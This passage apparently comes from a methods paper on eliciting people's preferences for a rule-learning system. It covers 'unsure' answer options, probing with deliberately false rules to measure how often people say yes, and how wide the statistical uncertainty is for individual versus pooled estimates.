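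An "unsure" option lets people avoid inventing an opinion, and adding one to a survey can change the results greatly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tracking how often people use it, because frequent use may mean the question is unclear. The option also helps people who are torn between priorities, as in Flanigan and Si's simulations. It is less useful against acquiescence, since someone who agrees out of politeness may not feel unsure.

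A designer can measure the false-yes rate directly by asking people to confirm deliberately false rules. Siu and colleagues did something similar when they mixed valid robot rules with invalid ones. For preferences, the designer can write false rules that contradict a person's own labels. If she has accepted several medical answers without a warning, the learner can ask whether every medical answer needs one. A yes means she has approved a rule she does not want, one of her labels was wrong, or she has changed her mind, so the learner should ask about one of those answers again. The false rules should be as plausible as the learner's real proposals, because rejecting an absurd rule shows only that she read it.

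One person's answers give only a rough estimate of how often she approves false rules. If she approves 4 of 20, the estimated rate is 20%, but the 95% range runs from 8% to 42%, which is too wide to tell whether she is above or below the 37% crossover in the warning example. If ten people together approve 40 of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%, but it then describes the group, and one person who agrees with everything may go unnoticed.
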